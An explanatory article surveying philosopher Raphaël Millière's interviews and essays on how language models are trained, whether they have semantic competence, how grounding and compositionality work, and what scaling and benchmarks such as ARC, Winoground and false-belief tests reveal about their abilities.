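# Raphaël Millière's interviews on what language models can do and understand

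## Who is Raphaël Millière, and where has he spoken about language models?

Raphaël Millière is a philosopher of cognitive science who studies what artificial neural networks can and cannot do. Since 2020 he has worked mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These are neural networks trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. He has explained them to general audiences in podcasts, magazine essays and the press. People who discuss these models in public tend to take one of two views, which Millière calls deflationary (the models merely predict words) and inflationary (they are close to human intelligence). He places himself somewhere in between.

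Millière wrote his doctorate at Oxford between 2015 and 2020, spent three years at Columbia University in New York and two at Macquarie University in Sydney, and returned to Oxford in 2025 as an associate professor and fellow of Jesus College, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Raphaël Millière*. His doctorate was about self-consciousness, which he still works on. He argues from evidence about altered states that conscious experience does not always involve consciousness of oneself.

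Millière first became interested in language software around 2015, when he needed programs that process text for a side project, he told Michael Dello-Iacovo in the Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023), a podcast from an organisation that wants people to extend moral concern to more beings. He learned to train a model from scratch and began to think that philosophers were missing something, because they had written a good deal about neural networks in the 1990s but had hardly updated that work since. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, just as he was finishing at Oxford and about to start at Columbia. He remembered earlier models as able to write grammatical sentences but do little else that was impressive, and GPT-3 persuaded him to change his main subject. Many philosophers of AI were already working on ethics, so he took up what he called foundational questions,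 such as whether a model understands language and in what sense. He expected the answers to inform the ethics later.

### How a language model learns

Millière gave his fullest explanation of the machinery to the physicist Sean Carroll, in Mindscape's *Raphaël Millière on How Artificial Intelligence Thinks*.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. "Freedom" might become "free" and "dom". The model can usually process a new word because its parts are already in the vocabulary, whereas a model limited to whole words could not.

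The network is a stack of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. GPT-3 has 175 billion of these weights, or parameters. Millière warned Carroll not to take the comparison with a brain very seriously, because a single biological neuron's behavior is so complicated that simulating it takes a fairly complex artificial network.

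Before training, the weights are random, so the network's first predictions are no better than chance. The training program draws a sequence from a corpus of hundreds of thousands of books and much of the internet, including all of English Wikipedia, and the network predicts what follows. Millière's example was "Paris is the capital of...". If the network predicts something other than "France", the program measures the error and sends a signal back from the output layer towards the input layer, adjusting the weights slightly to improve the next prediction in a similar context. Computer scientists call this backpropagation. The program repeats the cycle millions of times.

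He simplified one thing for his listeners. A network does not produce a single guess that is simply right or wrong. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln p("France")

If the network gives "France" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, compared with about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training lowers the average loss over the whole corpus.

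Carroll asked whether the network starts as a blank slate. Millière answered that it does in one sense, because its weights start out random, but not in another, because engineers choose the architecture, which makes some things easier to learn than others (an "inductive bias"). Modern language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network model relations between the words in a sequence, such as the agreement between a verb and its subject, though nobody writes the rules of grammar into it.

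Millière told the Sentience Institute that the distributional hypothesis explains why predicting words can teach a network about their meanings. Linguists developed this hypothesis in the 1950s. It says that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Apple" and "pear" both appear next to "juice", for example, which is a clue that they have something in common. A network can store such clues by representing each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that gives the word a position in a space with many dimensions. "Apple" is then close to "pear" and far from unrelated words. In 2013, the program word2vec showed how well this works for single words. The transformer extended the approach to whole sequences, where order matters.

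A network at this stage continues text. To turn it into something like ChatGPT, developers fine-tune it with human feedback, a step Millière called "the little cherry on top". The model produces several answers to the same question, and recruited workers rank them by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers then train the model further towards the kind of answer that people rank highly.

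Models were trained that way in early 2023. Developers have since added long phases of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, so his account now describes the first stages of training better than the whole process. His short answer to how the models work was next-word prediction. In his longer answer, he said that a network has to learn a great deal to predict so well in so many contexts, and that researchers were still trying to find out what it learns, and disagreed.

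### GPT-3 and "bullshit", 2020

In July 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, the website Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, a set of nine short responses to the model by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Readers then prompted GPT-3 to answer the philosophers, and the site added extracts from the results. One extract, which came via Millière's Twitter account, contains the argument that human philosophers often take all intelligent behaviour to be a form of reasoning, when other mechanisms can produce it too.

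That is a decent rejoinder, but it is poor evidence of what GPT-3 usually wrote. According to a note on the page, the people behind these replies usually tried a few times and posted the best one. David Chalmers, one of the nine, did much the same in the comments, putting a reader's questions to the model two or three times until it produced answers he could endorse. Shannon Vallor, also among the nine, used another of Millière's experiments as evidence against GPT-3. He had prompted it to write an essay on the question "Can AI Be Conscious?", and she objected that the text reversed its position every few sentences. Vallor sees understanding as the sustained work of putting together a view that will hold up, and she saw nothing in GPT-3 built to do it.

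Millière set out his own view that September in the magazine Nautilus, in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020). The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in his book *On Bullshit*, to mean speech intended to persuade without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter cares only about the effect on the listener and may say things that are true. Millière called GPT-3 "an artificial bullshit engine", and a surprisingly good one.

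Millière recognized that Frankfurt's term "bullshitter" only partly fits GPT-3. A bullshitter wants to persuade somebody, and Millière wrote that GPT-3 has no intention to deceive or convince. But like a bullshitter, it produces text without regard for truth. Its training rewards likely text, which is often accurate, but accuracy is a by-product. Millière therefore advised checking its answers independently, however right they sound, and remarked that the model excels at fiction, where accuracy matters less.

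Millière said that whether GPT-3 understood what it wrote depends largely on how much one includes in the definition of "understanding". A child learns "dog" by seeing dogs, or pictures of dogs, and hearing the name, so the child's concept includes barking and four legs. GPT-3 had only the word's distribution in text, and Millière thought this explained why it struggled with common-sense questions about how familiar objects look and behave. He also said it lacked the intentions, beliefs and desires that drive human speech. Yet he allowed that it might be no exaggeration to credit GPT-3 with "its own form of semantic competence", that is, some ability to process the meaning of words. The same essay, written two years before ChatGPT, thus already contained in outline the cautious middle position of his later interviews.

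In 2020, Millière worried about the social harms of language models. They could fill the internet with text from a source that has no concern for human values, and people might start to dismiss each other online as machines instead of answering each other's arguments. He also expected trouble for schools and universities. He had used an online service based on GPT-3 to produce a philosophical essay about GPT-3, selecting from several trials, and several colleagues told him it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate and earn a fairly decent grade. This may well be the essay that Daily Nous quoted. He worried too about anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human mental traits to something without sufficient evidence. People had done that in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that worked by matching keywords, and GPT-3 was far more convincing.

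Millière returned to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit on Mindscape in 2023, this time distinguishing plain language models from fine-tuned ones. He told Carroll that plain models such as GPT-3 were "very prone to bullshitting", and that models fine-tuned with human feedback were a little less so. If he meant that fine-tuned models make fewer things up, that was the purpose of the extra training. But Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's disregard for the truth, which can't be judged by the number of errors, so it is less clear that anything has changed by his definition. The workers who rank answers reward what looks honest to them, and a model can score well while remaining as indifferent to the truth as GPT-3 was.

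### The interviews and their dates

Millière's first long interview was in June 2022 on *The Inside View*, a podcast whose host was seeking out people sceptical of existential risk from AI to state their arguments fairly. The same year, Nautilus published another of his essays, *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence*, about large pre-trained models and how they imitate what people produce. He gave interviews more often after ChatGPT appeared that November. In 2023 he was a guest on Machine Learning Street Talk's *Linguistics, Theory of Mind, Grounding*, on Mindscape, on Vasant Dhar's podcast Brave New World and on the Sentience Institute's podcast. While he was at Macquarie, Mia Funk interviewed him for *The Creative Process* in *How can we ensure that AI is aligned with human values?* The University of Oxford's *Professor Raphaël Millière* lists his later press work.

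| Date | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Daily Nous | GPT-3's "reply" to philosophers |
| 9 September 2020 | Nautilus | GPT-3 and bullshit |
| June 2022 | *The Inside View* | Generalisation, larger models, existential risk |
| 2022 | Nautilus | Large pre-trained models and mimicry |
| 13 March 2023 | Machine Learning Street Talk | Understanding, compositionality, grounding, theory of mind |
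| 20 March 2023 | Mindscape | How models work, meaning, goals, rights |
| 20 April 2023 | Brave New World | What goes on inside ChatGPT |
| 3 July 2023 | Sentience Institute | Overclaiming and underclaiming, intelligence, consciousness |
| Between 2023 and 2025 | *The Creative Process* (Funk) | Alignment with human values, creativity |
| 2024 | CNN, The Atlantic, Institute of Arts and Ideas | Generative AI, robots, Turing tests |
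| 2025 | The Guardian | Chatbots as a substitute for therapy |

Millière's own selection of interviews and talks adds a few more, including an episode of the podcast *Overthink* on computer-generated art and a talk at Congreso Futuro in Chile on how to talk to and about chatbots. It includes no interviews since he joined Oxford in 2025. Most of what he has said at length therefore dates from June 2022 to July 2023, and his later opinions are mainly in his papers.

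Release dates are only a rough guide to when Millière was speaking, and a few weeks matter here because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Mindscape's show notes (2023) give 20 March as the release date of Carroll's interview, although Columbia University's *Mindscape Podcast Interview with Raphaël Millière* (2023) is dated 16 March. The conversation took place before both dates, since Millière mentions a rumour that Microsoft will unveil GPT-4 "this coming Thursday". Carroll names GPT-4 as the newest model in his introduction, but he evidently recorded that afterwards. So when Millière talks about current models on Mindscape, he means GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT. The Sentience Institute published its interview in July, but in it Millière says that GPT-4 came out "just a few weeks ago", which puts the recording in the spring, closer to the Mindscape conversation than the release dates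 suggest.

The wording also needs some care. The Sentience Institute warns that its automated transcript is imperfect. In it, Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, appears as "Joseph Eisenberg", and word embeddings, the vectors described above, become "word emitting models". Other errors look like ordinary slips by someone talking without notes. Millière credits "The Tyger" to John Keats instead of William Blake, and on Mindscape he said GPT-3 had 175 parameters, leaving out "billion" until Carroll asked about it.

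The Mindscape transcript puts Carroll's initials on three passages, at 1:00:52, 1:10:55 and 1:12:18, that plainly continue Millière's answers. In the last of them, Millière proposes replacing talk of "understanding" with "semantic competence" and says that language models have some degree of it. This is his central claim about language models, so the error could mislead readers about who holds which view.

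## Did he say that language models understand language?

Millière gave a qualified yes in a 2023 interview with the Sentience Institute. He said that language models do not understand language as people do, partly because nobody teaches them words by pointing at things, as adults do with children. But he thinks understanding comes in degrees, and he said the models have limited but real semantic competence, the term he prefers to "understanding".

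### "All it does is predict the next word"

On Mindscape, Carroll raised the most common reason for thinking that models understand nothing, which is that they only predict the next word. Millière replied with a comparison to evolution, which can be described as maximising organisms' genetic fitness, roughly their success in passing on their genes. It would be odd to conclude from this that Millière was only maximising his genetic fitness while he talked to Carroll, and therefore wasn't thinking. Similarly, training may produce abilities that nobody would guess from the training goal.

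The comparison with evolution is a good answer to people who infer from the training goal alone that a model cannot think, but it gives no reason to believe that a model can. Evolution also shaped bacteria, which don't reason. Millière called the analogy rough and said that what models learn is an open empirical question. A critic could add that evolution and training reward different things. Animals that misjudge cliffs die, but training doesn't penalize a network for being wrong about cliffs as long as it predicts what people write about them.

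Millière still uses the argument. In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), he and Buckner call the inference from "trained to predict words" to "only predicts words" the redescription fallacy. They add that chatbots are also fine-tuned for other goals, so "trained to predict words" doesn't describe all of their training. But they accept that some questions can be answered before training begins. For example, complexity theorists can prove that a transformer of a given design cannot solve certain problems. It is also reasonable to ask whether text alone could teach a network about the world. The training goal can therefore be a reason to doubt a particular ability, if someone explains why training for that goal could not produce it.

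### One ability at a time

Millière complained to the Sentience Institute that newspaper opinion pages printed only the deflationary view of ChatGPT, that it was "as dumb as a toaster", and the inflationary view, that it was perhaps a few years from wiping us out. He thought people found both views comforting because each offers a definite answer. He also thought both were risky, because hype encourages people to trust false answers, while calling ChatGPT autocomplete leaves them unprepared for impersonation and manipulation that a phone's autocomplete could never carry out.

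Millière proposed studying one ability at a time instead of asking whether models are intelligent, an approach he called "divide and conquer". Researchers would ask separately whether a model can reason, whether it has anything like beliefs or desires, and whether it can process the meaning of a word. They may have to split each question again before an experiment can answer it, and the answers may differ from one ability to another. In one conversation with Carroll, Millière said that models had some semantic competence and, in a weak sense, imagination, but he doubted that they had goals of their own.

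He set the word "understanding" aside because some people, including the philosopher John Searle, take it to include a conscious awareness of meaning. The term "semantic competence" lets him ask what a model can do with meaning and leave consciousness for a separate discussion. But someone who believes that understanding is the conscious grasp of meaning could agree with everything Millière says about competence and still deny that language models understand language.

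### The eucalyptus expert

Millière further divides semantic competence into referential and inferential competence, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Diego Marconi. Referential competence is the ability to relate words to things in the world, which people show when they name a dog, point to one, or fetch a fork when asked. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to other words, which people show when they define a term, offer a synonym, or paraphrase a sentence.

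On Mindscape, Millière imagined a scientist in New York who has read everything about eucalyptus trees but never seen one. In a forest, this expert might be unable to tell a eucalyptus from a similar tree. Someone who grew up among eucalyptus trees would recognize them at once but might be unable to say much about their biology. Each has part of what it takes to know the word "eucalyptus". Millière argued that language models resemble the scientist, because training on text teaches them in fine detail how words relate to each other.

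The example favours the models more than it seems to, because the scientist has seen other trees and can use that experience of leaves and bark to understand the books. A model that learns only from text has no such experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in which a human has no such experience to draw on either. A learner who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more characters, and the learner never gets off the "merry-go-round".

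Linguists disagree about whether skill with words alone should be called semantic. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a magazine profile of the linguist Emily Bender, Weil (2023) contrasts her with Christopher Manning of Stanford. Bender holds that meaning requires things for words to refer to. Manning has proposed that a word's meaning is only the contexts in which people use it. If so, a system could learn meaning from text. Each view fits one part of Millière's division of meaning.

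He also argued that text carries traces of the world's structure. His example was a study of colour words by Ellie Pavlick, which the reference list for his Machine Learning Street Talk episode identifies as Roma Patel and Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. In his somewhat simplified account, the study compared a language model's representations of colour words with the RGB system, which describes each colour by its amounts of red, green and blue light. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), blue is (0, 0, 255) and a standard orange is (255, 165, 0), so orange is closer to red (165 units away) than to blue (about 397). Millière reported that the relations between the model's representations of colour words matched the relations between the colours.

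If so, a network can learn something true about colours without seeing any. But a person blind from birth can also learn that orange lies between red and yellow, and still can't pick out an orange shirt. The finding supports Millière's claim about inferential competence, and also indicates that the relations between words partly reflect relations between things.

### Parrots and chameleons

Bender denies that the models have any semantic competence. She calls them stochastic parrots, systems that string words together according to probability "without any reference to meaning", in the definition that Weil quotes. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea with a story about two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, and begins to impersonate one islander. This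 works until the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it cannot help.

The story has turned out to be a poor forecast. Chatbots learn from far more text than two castaways would exchange, and they readily give sensible advice about bears. Bender can reply that a system may give good advice about bears without its words referring to bears.

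In his 2022 essay *Moving Beyond Mimicry in Artificial Intelligence*, Millière answered the parrot comparison mainly by arguing that language models do more than copy. They reuse phrases, as people do, but they also write sentences nobody has written before and can use an invented word after a user defines it in the prompt. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw a confused grizzly bear in a calculus class, though its training pictures are very unlikely to have included one.

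He proposed calling the models stochastic chameleons because they blend in with whatever context they are given. If a user supplies the opening of a Jane Austen novel, the model continues with a paragraph that sounds like Austen but appears nowhere in her work. If given a few lines from the forum 4chan, it continues with abuse, and if asked leading questions about a sentient AI, it answers as one would.

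Millière conceded a good deal to Bender with the new name. A chameleon changes colour without analysing its surroundings, and he wrote that mimicry "need not involve intelligence, or even agency". He suggested that a model selects the region of its vector space that fits the prompt much as a cuttlefish's skin reproduces nearby colours. He left open whether mimicry this good requires something more. Novel sentences are evidence against the claim that models stitch together old ones, but they are much weaker evidence that the sentences mean anything to the model, so Millière needed separate arguments about inferential competence and reference.

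### The blurry JPEG

In February 2023 the writer Ted Chiang made a subtler case in the New Yorker, in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. JPEG shrinks an image by discarding detail, so a computer can later rebuild only an approximation. Millière explained the principle to Carroll with a crude scheme in which a program saves every other pixel and fills each gap with the average of its neighbours. Between pixels of brightness 100 and 120, it would insert 110. As Millière told it, Chiang suggested that ChatGPT stores a blurred copy of the web and fills the gaps in a similar way.

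Millière admired the essay and agreed that machine learning and compression are closely connected, and that a model that can recite poems has clearly stored some of its training text. He objected to the comparison with decompression because it suggests that a model has memorised, say, every other word of a poem and guesses the ones in between, whereas he thought that models generalise to cases unlike anything in their training data.

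He supported this with a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on interpolation and extrapolation. By one geometric definition, a model interpolates when a new case falls inside the region enclosed by its training cases, and extrapolates when the case falls outside. Many new cases fall inside when there are only a few dimensions, but almost none do when there are hundreds. Millière said that intuitions from filling in pixels therefore fail for language models. But the result supports his point less than he implied, because if nearly every new case counts as extrapolation, even a shallow guess does, and the term no longer distinguishes real generalisation from filling in gaps.

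A defender of Chiang could also say that the apparent novelty comes from the training data. People wrote the haikus and the explanations of quantum physics, so a haiku about quantum physics only combines what they supplied. Millière and Buckner take this kind of reply seriously, noting that researchers can often trace a model's abilities back to its data after the fact, and that plausible chess moves are not very mysterious in a model that has read thousands of chess games. They also cite studies showing that models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, which rules out plain copying. The remaining sceptics use a looser definition than the geometric one, saying that a model interpolates when a new task is similar enough to its training examples. They point to cases where a small change of wording ruins a model's performance. The argument is now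 about how far from familiar examples a model can go, and the answer may well differ between tasks and models.

### Can feedback tie a word to a thing?

Referential competence was the more controversial part of Millière's answer. He and Coelho Mollo, a philosopher at Umeå University, argued in April 2023 that some chatbots have internal states that refer to things in the world, even if the chatbots learned only from text. Millière summarised the argument for the Sentience Institute and, after moving to Macquarie, discussed it for about an hour with Daniel Bashir on The Gradient's podcast.

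Philosophers and computer scientists use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and perception, between words and other words, and between speakers who adjust to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents, is the kind that matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but maintains that the problem is still unsolved.

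Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog. They start from a widely held theory of representation, on which an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and has survived evolution, learning or training because it carried that information.

Text can satisfy the information condition. The people who write it live in the world, so what they write about Paris depends on Paris through a long chain. Humans rely on similar chains for quarks and ancient cities.

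Fine-tuning is meant to satisfy the survival condition. Suppose a developer asks a model for the capital of France and it answers "Berlin". A human marks the answer wrong, and further training makes it less likely. Millière argues that a fact about France makes the answer wrong, not the statistics of text. Training therefore preserves internal states that help the model answer accurately, and it preserves them because they carry information about the world. According to the theory, those states now represent what they carry information about.

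Millière told the Sentience Institute that adding images does not by itself achieve this. An image generator such as DALL-E 2 learns from pairs of pictures and captions. The software cuts each picture into patches and treats them as additional tokens, so the model learns which visual tokens go with which words and may never learn more than relations between tokens. Attaching a finished language model to a robot does not help either. Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent robot models whose training rewards successful actions, because success depends directly on the world.

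The theory's weak point is human feedback, because raters judge an answer about France by what they believe about France. If most raters thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would strengthen whatever leads the model to say "Sydney". One could then argue, by the theory's own rule, that the states that survive training represent what raters will approve of, which in the French example happens to match the facts. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader commenting on the post, makes the related complaint that engineers also tune industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and that a person judges the success there too.

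Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that pupils also depend on their teachers' beliefs, and that a misinformed pupil still refers to Australia. That is a fair reply, though pupils can also check the facts for themselves. The two philosophers also make a more tentative argument that doesn't depend on raters. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position of the pieces, because doing so improves its predictions. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, have found such representations of the board and shown that they affect the moves the network produces. Millière's Machine Learning Street Talk episode had a segment on such "world models", and its references include Kenneth Li's work on the game Othello. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this argument mainly to formal domains, because ordinary text reveals the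 world much less completely than a record of moves reveals the strict rules of a game.

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not addressing whether models understand language. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. In the Sentience Institute interview, Millière did use grounding as evidence of something close to understanding, since he concluded that chatbots may have a limited form of referential competence.

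Millière's example of the eucalyptus expert shows why that is a further step. When the expert says "eucalyptus", the word refers to eucalyptus trees, thanks to a chain of books and botanists. Yet Millière rated the expert low on referential competence, because the expert can't recognise the tree. Feedback about capitals may likewise secure some reference, but it does not teach a model to point at anything. Images help with that. A model that can name the dog in a photograph passes one of Marconi's tests, regardless of what its internal states refer to.

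### "Man bites dog"

Sentences also raise the problem of compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. "Man bites dog" and "dog bites man" contain the same words but describe different events. Millière told Carroll that natural language follows the principle only roughly, since nobody could work out the meaning of an idiom from its words.

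Critics of neural networks have long argued that they cannot handle this. A traditional symbolic program has a symbol for each word and places the symbols in a structure, with one slot for the biter and another for the bitten. A network represents words as vectors, and simple ways of blending vectors lose the order:

man + bites + dog = dog + bites + man

The critics also pointed to what they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and a symbolic program can get from one to the other just by swapping two symbols.

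Millière answered that transformers combine words in another way. They keep a separate vector for each word and adjust it as it passes through the layers. Attention modules read information from some parts of the vector space and write information to others. In a much simplified picture, the vector for "dog" changes differently in the two sentences:

- in "dog bites man": dog → dog + subject
- in "man bites dog": dog → dog + object

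If the network stores the role in a separate part of the vector, later layers can use it without changing the information that makes the word mean "dog". The network can then tell the sentences apart, even though it never builds the row of symbols that a traditional program would.

One way to look for grammatical structure in a language model is to train a second, simpler program to read it off the network's internal activity. Researchers have recovered whole sentence diagrams in this way. Millière warned Carroll that such decoding shows only a correlation, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes. Millière and Buckner give the example of sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are...", where the verb must agree with "keys" and not with the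 nearer noun. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activity, it got worse at choosing the verb.

Millière later helped run an experiment of this sort himself. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on 450,000 artificial programs. A short example would be:

k = 2
j = k
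w = j
w?

The network has to answer 2. The real programs had 17 lines, many of them distractions, with up to four steps between question and answer. Keeping track of which value belongs to which letter is called variable binding, and critics had long doubted that networks could learn it without a memory designed for it.

At first the network learned only to answer with a digit, and got about 12% right. Then it began using a shortcut, choosing numbers from the first two lines, and reached 56%. Much later in training it learned to follow the chain, and in the end answered more than 99.9% of new programs correctly.

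To find out how, the researchers reran each program with a different starting number, say 7 instead of 2. They then copied pieces of the network's internal state from the altered run into the original one. If copying a piece changed the answer to 7, that piece had been carrying the value. They found that particular attention heads, the units that move information between positions, passed the number along the chain step by step. The network had also kept its shortcut, and often sent the number straight to the end in an early layer when the answer to a longer chain was in the first line.

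This is strong causal evidence that a transformer can learn to bind values to variables without a built-in mechanism for it, which many critics had doubted. It is more limited evidence about chatbots, because the network had 37.8 million weights, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's, and its letters stood only for digits. Wu and colleagues cite other studies that found related binding mechanisms in language models, including vectors that link an entity to its attributes.

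## Did he think models could reason, and that larger ones would be enough?

Millière thought that language models could do some reasoning, but he doubted that making them larger would be enough to reach human-level intelligence. He calls the view that it would be enough "scaling maximalism". On the podcast The Inside View in June 2022, he described a test that might change his mind. Models have since passed much of it, though mostly not because they got larger.

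### The coffee test

Millière took his idea of intelligence from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at one task reveals little about a system's intelligence, and that researchers should look at how well it copes with tasks nobody prepared it for. A program that has learned from photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones, which Chollet calls local generalisation. Broad generalisation means coping with situations the programmers didn't foresee, across a range of tasks. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test of this in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house, find the coffee maker and make a cup of coffee. People go further, in what Chollet calls extreme generalisation, and the example Millière gave the Sentience Institute was putting a man on the moon.

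GPT-3 could do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, but Millière suspected that Chollet would not count this as broad generalisation. GPT-3 could do sums, for example, but its training text contained plenty of arithmetic, so sums were hardly new to it. Millière thought models were becoming more general but were still much less general than people. He saw no contradiction in being impressed by them while listing what they couldn't do.

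### What scaling laws measure

Another guest on the podcast, the graduate student Ethan Caballero, defended the opposite view in The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*. People who hold it often point to scaling laws, which relate a model's size and training data to its loss, the measure of prediction error. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, given enough data and computing power, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly like this:

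loss ∝ N^(−0.076)

A model ten times as large therefore has a loss about 16% lower, since 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84.

Millière objected to people talking as if these curves plotted intelligence. They plot loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and don't show which abilities come with better prediction. He thought loss was at best a proxy for a narrow kind of intelligence, so nobody could extrapolate from it to human intelligence.

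He added that "scale is all you need" is false if taken literally. Its supporters cited recent systems such as the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen, Google's language model PaLM, and DeepMind's Gato, which could play video games and control a robot arm. All of them had needed at least minor changes to the architecture. Gato's designers also had to find a way to turn button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into tokens.

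A supporter of scaling can accept this, because most of a model's ability could still come from its size even if it also needs small adjustments. Millière seems to have recognised this, since he said the real question was how much inductive bias and prior knowledge a model needs.

### The test he set himself

Millière said it would give him pause if something like a current transformer reached human level on some of the hardest benchmarks of the day "just by having massive models with minimal changes to the architecture". He named Chollet's ARC, all the tasks in BIG-bench, and Winoground.

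Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. People find this easy, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives human scores of 97% and 98%. Scores barely rose as language models grew larger, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet's team released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% and won the first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

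BIG-bench is a collection of 204 tasks, from logic puzzles to guessing a film from a row of emoji. Researchers soon focused on 23 tasks where no model had beaten the average human rater. By early 2025 the best models scored around 90% on those 23, and Google DeepMind produced a harder set to replace them. Developers rarely report results for all 204 tasks, so this part of Millière's test has no clear outcome.

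Winoground tests whether a model that processes pictures is sensitive to word order. Each of its 400 examples has two pictures and two captions that use the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People match everything correctly in 85.5% of the examples. In 2022 no model did much better than chance (about 17%). Yinglun Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 had scored higher than people, but their method exploited the fact that each picture goes with exactly one caption.

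So models have done most of what Millière asked on the benchmarks. His condition about architecture is harder to judge, because the leading companies no longer publish their designs. As far as outsiders can tell, o3 and its successors are still transformers, so the architecture may have changed little. But developers did not get these results "just by having massive models". They had also added reinforcement learning on checkable problems and let the models write out long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had also trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles.

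Making models larger was not the only way to make progress on ARC. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small transformer that learned from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It worked only on ARC puzzles, and its 44% is for the public set, so it is only loosely comparable to GPT-4o's 5%. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, said in November 2025 that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that research was what mattered again.

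Millière was right that scale alone would not be enough. He had less reason to expect that models would need a different architecture, because much of what they lacked turned out to be a new kind of training and more time to work on each answer.

### Passing the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the American test for new lawyers. Millière told the Sentience Institute that the result was impressive, but he had two worries about it.

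The first was data contamination. Models learn from so much text that the exam questions, or close variants of them, may be in it. OpenAI had tried to control for this, but Millière thought its success was debatable. He admitted that the boundary is blurred, since students also prepare by memorising past papers.

His other worry was the gap between performance, such as an exam score, and competence, the ability that the score is supposed to measure. When people pass the bar exam, their score is decent evidence that they know the law. The same score is weaker evidence about a model, which may find the answers in some other way, perhaps by memory or by a shortcut that wouldn't occur to a person. He had seen a human version of the problem in his own teaching, when an exam question turned out to have a shortcut.

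Even the percentile was doubtful, because the original comparison included many people who had already failed the exam. Eric Martínez recalculated it in 2024 and put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers.

Millière had similar complaints about *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper of about 150 pages in which Microsoft researchers described their experiments with an early version of GPT-4. One of its best-known examples was a unicorn that GPT-4 drew by writing graphics code. Feats like this impressed people because the model had to put together what a unicorn looks like and how to use a programming language, as George Musser explained in Scientific American's *Should We Care About AI’s Emergent Abilities?*

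Millière said that the paper mostly collected successes, and he wanted to know whether GPT-4 would do as well if someone changed the prompt. The paper reminded him of an advertisement. He also said that outsiders couldn't check the successes properly, because the public version of GPT-4 responded differently to some of the same prompts, OpenAI kept updating it, and nobody outside the company could study its weights. He still thought GPT-4's abilities went well beyond a stochastic parrot's.

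### What does Sam think is in the bag?

Millière's main example of the gap between performance and competence was research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Conversation depends on it. If someone asks whether you are coming to a party and you say you have essays to grade, they have to infer that you mean no.

Psychologists test children's theory of mind, their grasp of what other people think, with stories about false beliefs. In one, a bag contains popcorn but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. A child who understands the story says that Sam expects chocolate. Michal Kosinski of Stanford gave such stories to language models. In February 2023 he reported that a version of GPT-3 from January 2022 solved 70% of them and one from November 2022 solved 93%, about as many as nine-year-olds do. He suggested that theory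 of mind might have emerged by itself.

Tomer Ullman of Harvard then made small changes to two of the stories, four to each. In one version the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she expects chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam couldn't read the label, and even when she had filled the bag herself. Millière concluded that people had an underlying competence the models lacked, and that the models' architecture was probably missing some components.

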